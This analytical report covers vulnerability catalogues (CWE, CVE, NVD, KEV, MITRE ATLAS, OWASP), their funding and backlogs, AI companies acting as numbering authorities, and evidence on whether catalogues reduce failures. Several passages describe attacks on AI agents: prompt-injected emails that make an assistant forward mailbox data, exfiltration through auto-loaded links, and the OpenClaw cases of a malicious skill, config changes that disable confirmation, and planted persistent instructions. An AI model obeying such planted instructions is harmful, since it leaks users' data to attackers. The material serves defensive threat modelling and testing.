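CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, took about 20 months from first proposal to publication. According to the history reproduced by CIRCL, a contributor with the username Manjesh24 sent CWE a proposal covering prompt injection in March 2023, and another, JosephTLucas, sent one in August. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the main submission on 21 June 2024. CWE's AI working group discussed it over several meetings and gave feedback on many parts of the text. MITRE published the entry in CWE version 4.16 in November 2024, including portions of both earlier proposals.

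By then prompt injection had been on OWASP's list for over a year and in ATLAS for 13 months. Adding an entry to CWE is harder, because it needs a place in a hierarchy (this one is under CWE-77, command injection) and instructions on when to use a different entry. That may explain the five months after Rattray's submission. It is less clear why the first proposal took more than a year to get that far.

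The delay still affects anyone who counts flaws. A CNA that published a prompt injection flaw in 2023 had to give it another label, so a search for CWE-1427 will miss it unless someone has relabelled the record.

MITRE has changed the entry four times since September 2025, adding references, examples and links to other entries. None of the listed changes altered the definition. The entry is still marked "Incomplete", and its guidance still doesn't specify which entry to use for indirect injection through an untrusted source.

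### When security companies write the entries

Security companies write or sponsor a good deal of what is in these catalogues, and they gain if customers worry more. Praetorian, for example, sells security testing, and CWE-1427 advises developers to test their products with known attacks. The advice is sound, and the entry doesn't favour a particular product.

They also know things that standards bodies learn late or not at all. Zenity helped MITRE write the agent techniques that were added to ATLAS in September 2025. At the time, NIST's taxonomy had only two paragraphs on agents, and without such help ATLAS would probably have covered them just as briefly.

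I expect the bias to show up more in the choice of subject than in false statements. Companies study the problems their products address, and fewer have products for preventing accidents than for preventing attacks. A catalogue can therefore cover attacks more than accidents even if every entry is accurate.

Companies have an incentive to disclose little about vulnerabilities in their own products. Microsoft decided how much the CVE record for EchoLeak would reveal, and limited the description to one sentence. Such companies also help set the rules. In an article for runZero (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, describes the board as "pretty heavy with U.S.-based software vendors".

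The two groups have most of the evidence, so excluding either would lose too much of it. CWE partly addresses conflicts of interest by publishing each contributor's name, employer and date of contribution. This takes little effort and lets readers check whether the company that proposed an entry also sells the recommended fix.

### The funding scare of April 2025

CISA pays for the CVE Program and MITRE runs it under contract. In April 2025, about a day before the contract was due to expire, CISA extended it, reportedly by 11 months to March 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*, 2025). If the contract had lapsed, existing records would have survived, but nobody else was ready to run the system that hundreds of CVE Numbering Authorities use to publish new ones.

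Several alternatives emerged or gained attention, and they would replace different parts of the programme:

- The CVE Foundation is a non-profit that members of the CVE Board announced during the crisis. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) describes it as a possible new home for collecting and managing the records. It would mainly change who governs and pays.
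- The EU Vulnerability Database, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives Europe its own source of vulnerability data. But it is built around CVE numbers, so it still depends on the programme.
- GCVE, from CIRCL in Luxembourg, decentralises the numbering. Participating organisations can issue identifiers without going through a central body. An existing CVE number gets a GCVE equivalent with the prefix "GCVE-0", so the two systems can coexist.

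GCVE offers the most protection against a lapse in US funding, but it has no central authority that can stop two organisations from giving the same flaw different numbers, the confusion CVE was set up to end.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that other governments help fund and run an international successor to CVE. CISA rejects private stewardship, arguing that companies would put shareholders ahead of national security. That conflict of interest is real, but a non-profit with many funders would have no shareholders, and CISA is defending its own role.

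In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's work on vulnerability response, said that contracts and funding were secure and that "Funding has never been an issue" (Infosecurity Magazine). Cerkovnik gave no details, and the statement is hard to reconcile with the events of 2025 unless Cerkovnik meant that the money existed and the contracting went wrong. According to Beardsley, the money still comes one year at a time. Cerkovnik has since resigned and plans to start a new job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

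Congress has considered a more permanent arrangement. Amendment 812 to the annual defence bill would put the programme into law under CISA and let its funding remain available until spent. It would also replace the present board, which has 21 members and three liaisons, with one of at most 15. CISA's director, who cannot appoint board members today, would appoint the rotating members and could remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty.

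Beardsley likes much of this but worries that explicit US control could push other countries to build separate numbering systems, though Beardsley also notes that those countries cooperate readily with NASA. On 30 June 2026 the House voted down the rule for debating the defence bill, so the House didn't reach the amendment. In August officials warned Congress against rules that would make the programme less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

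### What an unenriched record lacks

Secure funding alone would not solve the problem of volume. Submissions to the NVD rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind, with a backlog dating from early 2024.

The number of new CVE records has since grown faster than forecast. In April 2026 Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected 70,135 for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025. CNAs had published more than 67,000 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. If NIST matched its 2025 output, it could enrich about 44% of that total.

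On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped enriching every vulnerability record, and it now puts exploited flaws and flaws in federal or critical software first. It moved the backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can request a particular record by email, and NIST will get to it as resources allow. At a conference on 15 April, NIST's Harold Booth said that with current methods "this is just something we can't keep up with", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

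An unenriched record still has a number, a description and at least one link. Unless the CNA supplied them, it may lack:

- a product identifier that software can read. A company's scanner compares a list of installed programs with the identifiers in the records. If a record names the product only in words, the scanner may find no match, and the company may never learn that it is exposed.
- a severity score. A policy such as "fix everything above 9 within a week" does nothing about a flaw with no score.
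- a type of weakness. Without it, nobody can easily find similar flaws or count how often developers make the same mistake.

Two recent records for AI products show how much a record's completeness depends on the CNA. Amazon's record for Kiro Web includes severity scores, a weakness type and a machine-readable product identifier. A record from the same month covers a prompt injection flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. Its CNA, the security company VulnCheck, supplied severity scores and a weakness type, but the copy at CIRCL shows no machine-readable product identifier. VulnCheck published 10,299 records in 180 days, or about 57 a day, so even a small omission in its process would affect many users.

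A niche AI product probably won't meet NIST's criteria for priority unless a federal agency uses it. The remaining route is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists a flaw only after attackers have exploited it, too late to protect the first victims.

In September 2026 CISA promised better records in its plan for a "Quality Era", which covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on product identifiers, supported everything in the plan but complained that nothing in it would fix the growing share of new records without a machine-readable identifier. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck added that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the figures.

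### Do more records mean more risk?

Much of the recent growth comes from AI models that find flaws in ordinary software. On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum about them, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) record a sharp difference of emphasis.

Many participants described being overwhelmed, and some said there were ten times as many reports as before. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source maintainers, said the maintainers were receiving duplicates and false alarms, often in AI-written text so long that a genuine flaw was hard to spot. Other reports referred to files that didn't exist. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and several speakers wanted the companies that rely on it to contribute fixes and money as well as bug reports.

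The quality of the reports has improved, but this has helped less than one might expect. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, a large CNA, told a conference in August that the first four months of 2026 were full of "AI slop" and that most reports since then had been valid. The remaining bad reports are now so convincing that making the suggested change can be quicker than working out whether the flaw is real (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

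Gamblin, by then at Empirical Security, gave the forum a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list means that people are finding and documenting more of the flaws that already existed. More organisations have become CNAs, which also raises the count. Only a small fraction of records ever require urgent action. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, said that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Both wanted people to track exploitation instead of the total number of published flaws.

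I find this interpretation of the total convincing. A flaw doesn't become more dangerous when it gets a number, and it may become less dangerous if the number leads to a fix. But this interpretation doesn't address the maintainers' concern, because a harmless report takes as long to check as a dangerous one, and often longer. It also depends on users being able to pick out the small fraction of flaws that matter. To do that, they need to know which products a flaw affects and how severe it is, and NIST can no longer add those details to every record.

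It is also uncertain how long exploitation will lag behind disclosure. Some participants said that AI was speeding up the writing of exploits too. If so, attackers could use a larger share of flaws, and past rates would be a poor guide.

Automation will probably take over part of the work. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. Classification looks harder to automate. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry for it. They often picked the right group of related weaknesses but the wrong entry within it. Okeke graded the models against NVD data, which contain mistakes, so the models may be somewhat better than they appeared.

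The forum's survey is weak evidence, because the organisers treated it as a trial run and people with a backlog had more reason to attend. Still, volunteers are not the only ones under pressure. Katie Noble, who leads Intel's response to product flaws and sits on the CVE Board, said in August that the programme was not "capable of keeping up at this point". Cerkovnik told another audience that week that the programme would find a way to scale.

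### AI companies as numbering authorities

The CVE Program has responded most directly by giving some of the numbering work to the companies whose models find the flaws. By August 2026 it had granted OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs for flaws that their models discover in certain software. The temporary status is separate from OpenAI's existing role as the CNA for its own products, and it doesn't change which flaws in AI models qualify for a number.

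The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms of a six-month trial. A participating company must have a person validate each finding, provide reproducible evidence, name the type of weakness, and identify the product by a link to its code or download page. It should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said they don't want one.

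The company may not assign a number if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. For other suppliers, it must first say that they can choose a different CNA. It can assign the number and publish the record if no CNA has done so after 72 hours.

These terms address several of the maintainers' complaints, and requiring a fix moves some of the work back to the company that found the flaw. The 72-hour limit is less reassuring, because a volunteer may be away for three days and attackers can learn where to look from a record published before a fix is ready. The terms require the companies to notify maintainers before disclosure and to minimise such exposure, but they set no minimum time for a repair.

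An AI company also benefits from a long list of discoveries because it advertises the company's models. One rule counters this incentive by forbidding a number for a flaw that matters only in unsupported or unrealistic installations, but the company itself makes that judgement first. When the programme reviews the trial, it would be useful to know how many records the companies published, how many were disputed by others, and how many led to a fix.

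### The US AI information-sharing centre

Public catalogues are slow by design, since CNAs often wait for a fix before they publish. Many industries therefore also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where members exchange warnings. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI security. The plan gave the job to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the national cyber director's office and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

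Progress on the federal AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that the proposal was still in a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do. A private body in Florida has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), but it is separate from the proposed federal centre.

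The government moved faster on flaws that AI finds in other software. An executive order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly manage. It checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones to the companies that can fix the flaws. Participation is voluntary, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that it doesn't replace the existing channels for disclosure. Gold Eagle could reduce the load on maintainers, but it doesn't do the work that the AI-ISAC was meant to do, which includes sharing reports of attacks on AI systems.

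By November, a White House task force on AI had discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, which already handles such reports, was absent from the public discussions about the task force. Experts told Geller that this absence could hamper work with operators of critical infrastructure (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

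Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate before sharing information about cyber threats. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they do, but in mid-November it was close to expiring.

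## How is a catalogue used to prevent a failure?

However well its editors maintain it, a catalogue prevents nothing until someone uses it to change a system. Before a record of one failure can prevent another, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Someone records it in useful detail.
3. A person building a similar system reads the record.
4. That person, or their employer, changes the system because of it.
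5. The change works.

If any step fails, the record has no effect, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that four of the steps each succeed 90% of the time but readers make a change only 20% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds in

0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 13%

of cases. Raising one of the 90% steps to 100% brings this to about 15%, while getting readers to act twice as often brings it to 26%. Adding entries to a catalogue does little good if few readers act on them.

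For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made AI models, surveyed 86 practitioners, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The developers were generally well aware of how AI can fail, but they often did too little about it, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete policies and guidance. The study doesn't show that they had read any catalogue, since they could have learned about failures from the news or from their own bugs.

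Some people learn from a catalogue indirectly, through advice that draws on it. For example, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre passes on OWASP's description of excessive agency in its public advice on AI assistants.

The recording step is also weak. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that researchers have used the AI Incident Database to help prevent failures in new systems, but only in narrow technical fields, because few incidents come with enough technical information. People can add a response to an incident, such as an explanation from the company involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have had one since that option began.

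### From an entry to a safeguard

Developers can first use a catalogue during threat modelling, before they build a product. They draw a diagram of how data will move through the product, mark each point where something untrusted comes in, and use the catalogue to help identify what could go wrong there.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft from the community behind the open-source agent, marks five such boundaries and lists 22 threats under ATLAS tactics. It rates 13 of them by likelihood and impact, and links each recommendation to the threats it addresses. It rates malicious "skills", the add-ons that users install, as critical, so one of its two most urgent recommendations is to run skills in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system. But according to the draft, no sandbox yet separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges.

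Testers can turn an entry into an attack on their own product. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester switch between models. A red team can also look for variations that nobody has listed. After fixing a flaw, a team can keep the attack as a regression test and run it after every later change to check that the flaw hasn't come back.

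Detection rules apply to a system already in use. A rule might raise an alert when an assistant tries to contact an address it has never used, right after reading an outside email. The alert can shorten an attack, but the first victim may already have lost data.

Lists of exploited flaws, such as the KEV catalogue, help security teams decide which patches to install first. They are more useful for the software around a model than for the model itself, because a patch rarely removes a model's weakness. For instance, OpenClaw users can look up one of its flaws by its number, CVE-2026-25253, to check whether their version is affected.

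The most reliable safeguard is a design that rules out a whole class of failure. For example, sending commands and data to a database separately prevents SQL injection. Similarly, an assistant with no way to send information out can't leak a mailbox, even if someone invents a new way to fool it. Such designs work without recognising the attack, but they usually make the product less useful.

### A worked example: an email assistant

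Suppose a team is building an assistant that summarises incoming email and sends replies. The team starts with the ATLAS entry on indirect prompt injection and the OWASP entry on excessive agency.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a very similar product, an assistant with a plug-in that can send mail as well as read it. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The team concludes that it must limit what the model can do once someone has fooled it.

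**Permissions.** OWASP's first remedy is a tool that can only read mail. That would be enough for an assistant that only summarises, but this one also has to reply, so the team splits it in two. One part reads the whole mailbox and writes summaries for the user, but can't send anything. The other drafts replies but can read only the conversation it is answering, and neither part can delete mail.

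With the split, an attacker's email can mislead the part of the assistant that replies, but that part has no access to the rest of the mailbox. A simpler rule allowing the assistant to reply only to people already in the conversation would not have been enough, because the attacker is one of them. The drawback of the split is that the assistant can no longer look up an older email to answer a customer.

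The split also leaves open the route EchoLeak used, a web address that the browser loads automatically, so the team has to block outside links and images in the summaries too.

**Human approval.** The user must approve each reply after seeing its recipients and full text. This addresses what OWASP calls excessive autonomy. OWASP's *LLM08*, an earlier edition of the entry, gives the example of a plug-in that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Approval can also catch honest mistakes, such as a reply that quotes the wrong price. But it depends on the user's attention, which Microsoft's red team wore down with repeated requests. Users are therefore asked for approval only before a reply is sent, so that they have fewer requests to read.

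In a regression test, the team puts a made-up secret in a test mailbox, adds an email with planted instructions, and asks the assistant for summaries and a reply. The test fails if the secret appears in a draft, a web address or a tool call. It checks the assistant's actions because a model can write a refusal and still leak the data.

One successful run proves little. If an attack works on only 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 runs all miss it is

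0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The team would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. It also needs varied test emails. *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections* (Heinzelmann and Port, 2025) found that an attacker could hide instructions for an AI email client inside an HTML email, so some of the test emails should contain text the user can't see.

| Failure | Limited permissions | Human approval | Regression test |
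|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the assistant email private messages to an attacker | Stop it, apart from what is in the same conversation | Stops it if the user notices | Catches it if the wording resembles a test email |
| Planted text sends data out through a link in a summary | Stop it only if the team also blocks links | Misses it, because nobody is asked to approve a summary | Catches it if the test checks links |
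| Planted text makes a summary false | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it unless the test also checks accuracy |
| The assistant deletes mail by mistake | Stop it | Not needed, because the assistant can't delete | Not needed, for the same reason |
| The assistant writes a wrong reply with no attacker involved | Miss it | Stops it if the user notices | Misses it, because every case contains an attack |

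The permission limits are the strongest of the three measures because ordinary code enforces them on every run. The regression test has the same gap as the InjecAgent benchmark, so the team should add ordinary tasks to it and check for unwanted changes afterwards.

None of the three measures would detect an attack on a real user, so the team would also need logs and alerts. OWASP separates measures that only limit damage from those that prevent excessive agency, and alerts only limit damage.

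### Finding the steps that attacks share

A developer can work through two entries in this way, but not through more than a hundred. In February 2026 MITRE used ATLAS to narrow the choice for OpenClaw. It investigated four cases that security researchers had made public within ten days:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read stored passwords through them, and gained full control of the container in which the agent ran.
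- Researchers published a booby-trapped skill, apparently the one that sixteen users ran. They exploited flaws in the skill registry to make it look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, turn off requests for confirmation and let an attacker run commands on the user's computer.
- The security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could get the agent to run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's later prompts, through which an attacker could keep sending commands.

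MITRE matched each step to an ATLAS technique and combined the four attacks in one graph. Recurring techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of an agent's own tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026) calls such shared steps "chokepoints" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. If three attacks all depend on changing the configuration, preventing that change stops all three, unless the attackers can find another route.

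The investigation also produced seven new techniques and a table of mitigations. In the table, MITRE recommends guardrails against prompt injection and limits on which tools the agent can use after reading untrusted data. MITRE had identified changes to the agent's configuration as an important step to block, but the table lists mitigations for them only as "still under investigation".

OpenClaw's own threat model gives this step little prominence. It lists configuration integrity checks among its medium-term recommendations, after the immediate and short-term ones. It maps its threats to nine ATLAS entries, and modifying an agent's configuration isn't one of them. A team that bases a threat model on a catalogue has to compare the two again as the catalogue grows.

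Four cases are too few to establish what attackers usually do. All four came from researchers, so the graph shows the routes researchers chose to explore and publish. Sundar's statement that adversaries "rely on" the shared techniques overstates this evidence. MITRE also suggests using a technique's maturity as a proxy for its likelihood in the real world, but maturity grades depend partly on which attacks people notice. The method is still a sensible way to choose what to fix first, and more cases, especially real attacks, would make it more convincing.

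### Do catalogues help people foresee problems?

Several experiments have tested the middle steps, where someone reads a catalogue and plans a change. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) studied air traffic management professionals as they assessed the security of a remotely operated control tower. With a catalogue, participants who weren't security experts identified threats and safeguards of the same quality as security experts did without one.

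This is encouraging for small teams that can't hire a specialist, but only 15 professionals took part, and just five of them were security experts working without a catalogue. Later statistical tests showed neither that the two groups differed nor that they were equivalent.

The participants' comments may be more useful than the scores. Non-experts worried most about finding their way around the catalogue. They found this harder with the general security catalogue, which had about 2,500 pages, than with the air traffic catalogue, which had about 155. Experts mainly wanted a common vocabulary and a final check that they had forgotten nothing.

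A newer approach shows developers relevant entries while they work. The tool Farsight reads the prompt someone is writing for an AI application and displays news articles about related incidents from the AI Incident Database. It also uses a language model to suggest how the application might be used, whom it might affect, and what harms it might cause.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested it on 42 people at Google, including engineers, product managers and linguists. Participants first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids to assess a tool for detecting toxic text, and afterwards listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each aid:

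| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite, a simpler version | +3.00 |
| A written guide with questions and a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm | −0.14 |

On average, the extra harms were no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. That finding is uncertain because the seven raters barely agreed, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The main statistical tests compared each group with its own earlier results. The final task came straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

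The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the incident database, because participants saw the articles together with the AI's suggestions. They rated the incident panel lower than the tool's other features, and some found its articles irrelevant to their application. The suggestions may have caused most of the tool's effect. The written guide changed how people thought, for example by getting more of them to consider how someone would use the product, but it didn't help them list more harms.

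*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes a risk report for an AI model, using 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the risk sections of 2,672 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. In a first study, 50 developers considered a model for use in hiring, and 74% preferred the report to an ordinary model card. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two similar models for a media task. With the reports, they explained their choices better and decided more cautiously.

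Choosing a different model is closer to prevention than listing imagined harms, because it changes the product. But the reports were also better organised than the model cards and included remedies, so the incidents may not explain the improvement.

The most recent of these trials suggests that people find it easier to recognise a risk than to plan a good response. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 AI practitioners who weren't privacy experts to assess one of two imaginary products, such as an assistant that summarises meetings. All used a taxonomy of 12 privacy risks. Half used a template, and the other half also received suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version each person had used.

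On a scale from 1 to 6, the experts gave the risks an average of 4.58 for relevance, but the plans only 3.86 for how well they addressed those risks. The practitioners were more confident and rated their own strategies as effective for 56 of the 72 risks. Plans made with the language model's help scored 4.37, compared with 3.35 for those made with the template. Everyone had the taxonomy, so the trial can't show how much it contributed.

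One participant said leadership would decide whether to act on a good plan. Another said developers might not pass on such a report, for fear of getting into trouble for missing something. Several wanted examples of how developers of similar products had solved the same problem, but many catalogue entries don't include any.

None of these experiments measured whether products failed less often in use. They are evidence that suitable material can help people identify risks, and weaker evidence that it leads to better decisions.

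### Do lists encourage box-ticking?

Critics of lists worry that a team will tick off each entry and stop thinking. Some developers do seem to treat documentation this way. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those used text identical to that of a small set of other cards. A company that must show a customer or regulator that it has considered a list of attacks is similarly tempted to do the minimum.

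Security teams can make the same mistake with detection rules. The MITRE research centre where Sundar is a director published a case study of 144 rules for Windows logs. It found that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques doesn't by itself show how deep or good the detection is. A rule may recognise only one of many ways to carry out a technique, yet a coverage chart would still mark the technique as covered.

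Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, takes nearly the opposite view. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise", and ATLAS can help prevent this. It offers no data. The two views are compatible, because a team with no list can also do a superficial review, with less to remind it of what it has missed.

The other worry is that a list contains only failures that someone has already thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) accepts that nobody can enumerate every possible harm from AI. It recommends using incident and risk repositories to supply examples for a wider analysis, which also looks at how parts of a system might interact. Farsight provides some support for this, because after using it, people thought of more harms for a new application without its help. The written guide,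 which combined general questions with a list of categories, had no such effect, so examples specific to the application may matter.

When a team consults a catalogue may matter too. The air traffic experts valued a catalogue as a final check, and one of Privy's users deliberately wrote down ideas before looking at the language model's suggestions. A team that starts with its own ideas keeps them and can still find out what it forgot.

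Flaws that both the team and the catalogue have missed are harder to find. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) propose testing threat models on applications deliberately built with known flaws. They used two, AzureGoat and the Vulnerable Bank Application, to compare their own AI-assisted tool with Microsoft's threat modelling tool. A team can then check its results against a list of flaws that doesn't depend on an expert's memory, but the list contains only flaws that people already know how to build.

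A catalogue can still help against a new attack if the team learns a general rule from an old one. For example, if the part of an email assistant that reads the whole mailbox can't send anything, many attacks that nobody has yet recorded will fail. Blocking the phrases in known malicious emails won't stop an attacker who uses different wording.

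## Have shared catalogues reduced failures in software, aviation and medicine?

Shared catalogues have sometimes reduced failures in these fields. Failures fell most clearly where somebody had to act on a record, or where engineers changed a product so that the mistake became hard to make. The evidence is much weaker where people only had a list to consult. Almost all the evidence is observational, because nobody has randomly assigned airlines or software companies to work without shared records, so each apparent success has other possible explanations.

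### Did the KEV catalogue speed up patching?

Software provides some of the best data because an outsider can scan the internet and see when a flaw disappears from an organisation's systems. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study by the security ratings company Bitsight, used such scans to track more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, mainly those visible from outside. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one.

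Most of that gap may have nothing to do with the catalogue. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws faster whether or not they are listed. Comparing flaws of equal severity shrinks the difference. Organisations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones among critical flaws and 1.8 times as fast among high-severity flaws, but no faster among medium-severity flaws. Even two critical flaws aren't fully comparable, since one that criminals are already using also attracts news coverage and vendor warnings. The catalogue also leaves out flaws that have no remedy.

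Anyone can read the catalogue, but CISA's 2021 directive required only federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by a deadline. This allows a better comparison, because agencies and everyone else faced the same flaws. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and everyone else fixed 34.2%. Across all the deadlines, agencies were about 15 percentage points ahead.

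Some of that lead could be due to size, because Edwards also found that larger organisations fix flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large. It would help to know whether agencies were equally far ahead on flaws outside the catalogue, because if so, the directive would explain little of the lead.

Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean*, use CISA's own figures to report that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies. It fell by 31% in state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. If the share in federal agencies would also have fallen by 31% without the directive, it would have ended at 69% of its starting level instead of 28%. The directive would then have removed about 59% of the long exposures that would otherwise have remained. But the second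 group chose to enrol in the scanning service, and CISA doesn't give either group's starting level.

CISA also found that listed flaws were fixed only nine days sooner on average than others, or 36 days on systems facing the internet. Both gaps are much smaller than the 447 days Bitsight found. Averages and medians can differ a lot, and the two studies looked at different organisations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

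Agencies apparently responded to the 2021 directive without the threat of punishment. It made them report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

That directive is no longer in force. Executive Gov reports that CISA's June 2026 directive revoked it, along with an older one on internet-facing systems. The catalogue continues, and a listing still helps determine how urgently agencies must fix a vulnerability. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch. This is sensible because patching doesn't remove an intruder. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, so there are no results yet.

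Results elsewhere are mixed. Tenable, a security company, cites a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%. SecurityBrief US reports that CISA's August 2026 review found operators of critical infrastructure were patching faster than in earlier years but still missing the recommended timelines. CISA added about 20% more flaws to its list in 2025 than the previous trend implied, so organisations may be fixing flaws faster and still falling behind.

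### Do vendors patch faster once a flaw is public?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined how publishing a vulnerability affects when vendors release a patch. It used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates disclosures, and the security website SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by a factor of nearly 2.5.

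For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a flaw, half of such flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would have one after about 27 days.

Arora and colleagues confirmed the result on another public dataset, but people choose when to publish, which weakens the causal claim. A researcher may keep quiet about a dangerous flaw and publish a minor one immediately, or publish because a patch is nearly ready. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but not for everything the researcher knew.

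Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016) shows that the estimated effect of disclosure depends heavily on the statistical model. The blog reanalysed 2,242 observations from the group's public data, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. The blog suggests this is because the worst flaws, which vendors dealt with first, tended to be disclosed privately. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it estimated that private disclosure made patches take 35% longer.

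The reanalysis is shaky, though. Its first model explained only about 15% of the variation, and a revised version gave a delay of 63%. The method also appears to contain a contradiction. According to the blog, the main variable equals 1 for private disclosure, but a positive coefficient in this type of model means faster patching, so the blog's conclusion follows only if the variable was coded the other way round. The 2010 paper remains the better evidence, although it covers a period before many of today's disclosure conventions existed.

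### The same weaknesses, year after year

Faster patching repairs known flaws but doesn't stop programmers from creating new ones. CWE is supposed to help prevent new flaws, but its yearly Top 25 list of the most severe and prevalent weaknesses is discouraging. Cross-site scripting, in which a website lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser, again ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL injection rose from third to second, although its standard fix has been known for decades. Nine of the top ten were also in the top ten the year before.

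Four entries had no rank in 2024, but three of them are types of buffer overflow, a long-known mistake. MITRE also changed its method in 2024, and its *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) attributes many changes in rank to that, so trends over several years are hard to interpret.

Attackers also exploit these weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of entries in the KEV catalogue come from weaknesses that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. In 2007 MITRE called flaws "unforgivable" if they came from a well-documented mistake and were trivial to exploit. Three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met that definition. CISA blames the culture of software companies, since the technical solutions exist.

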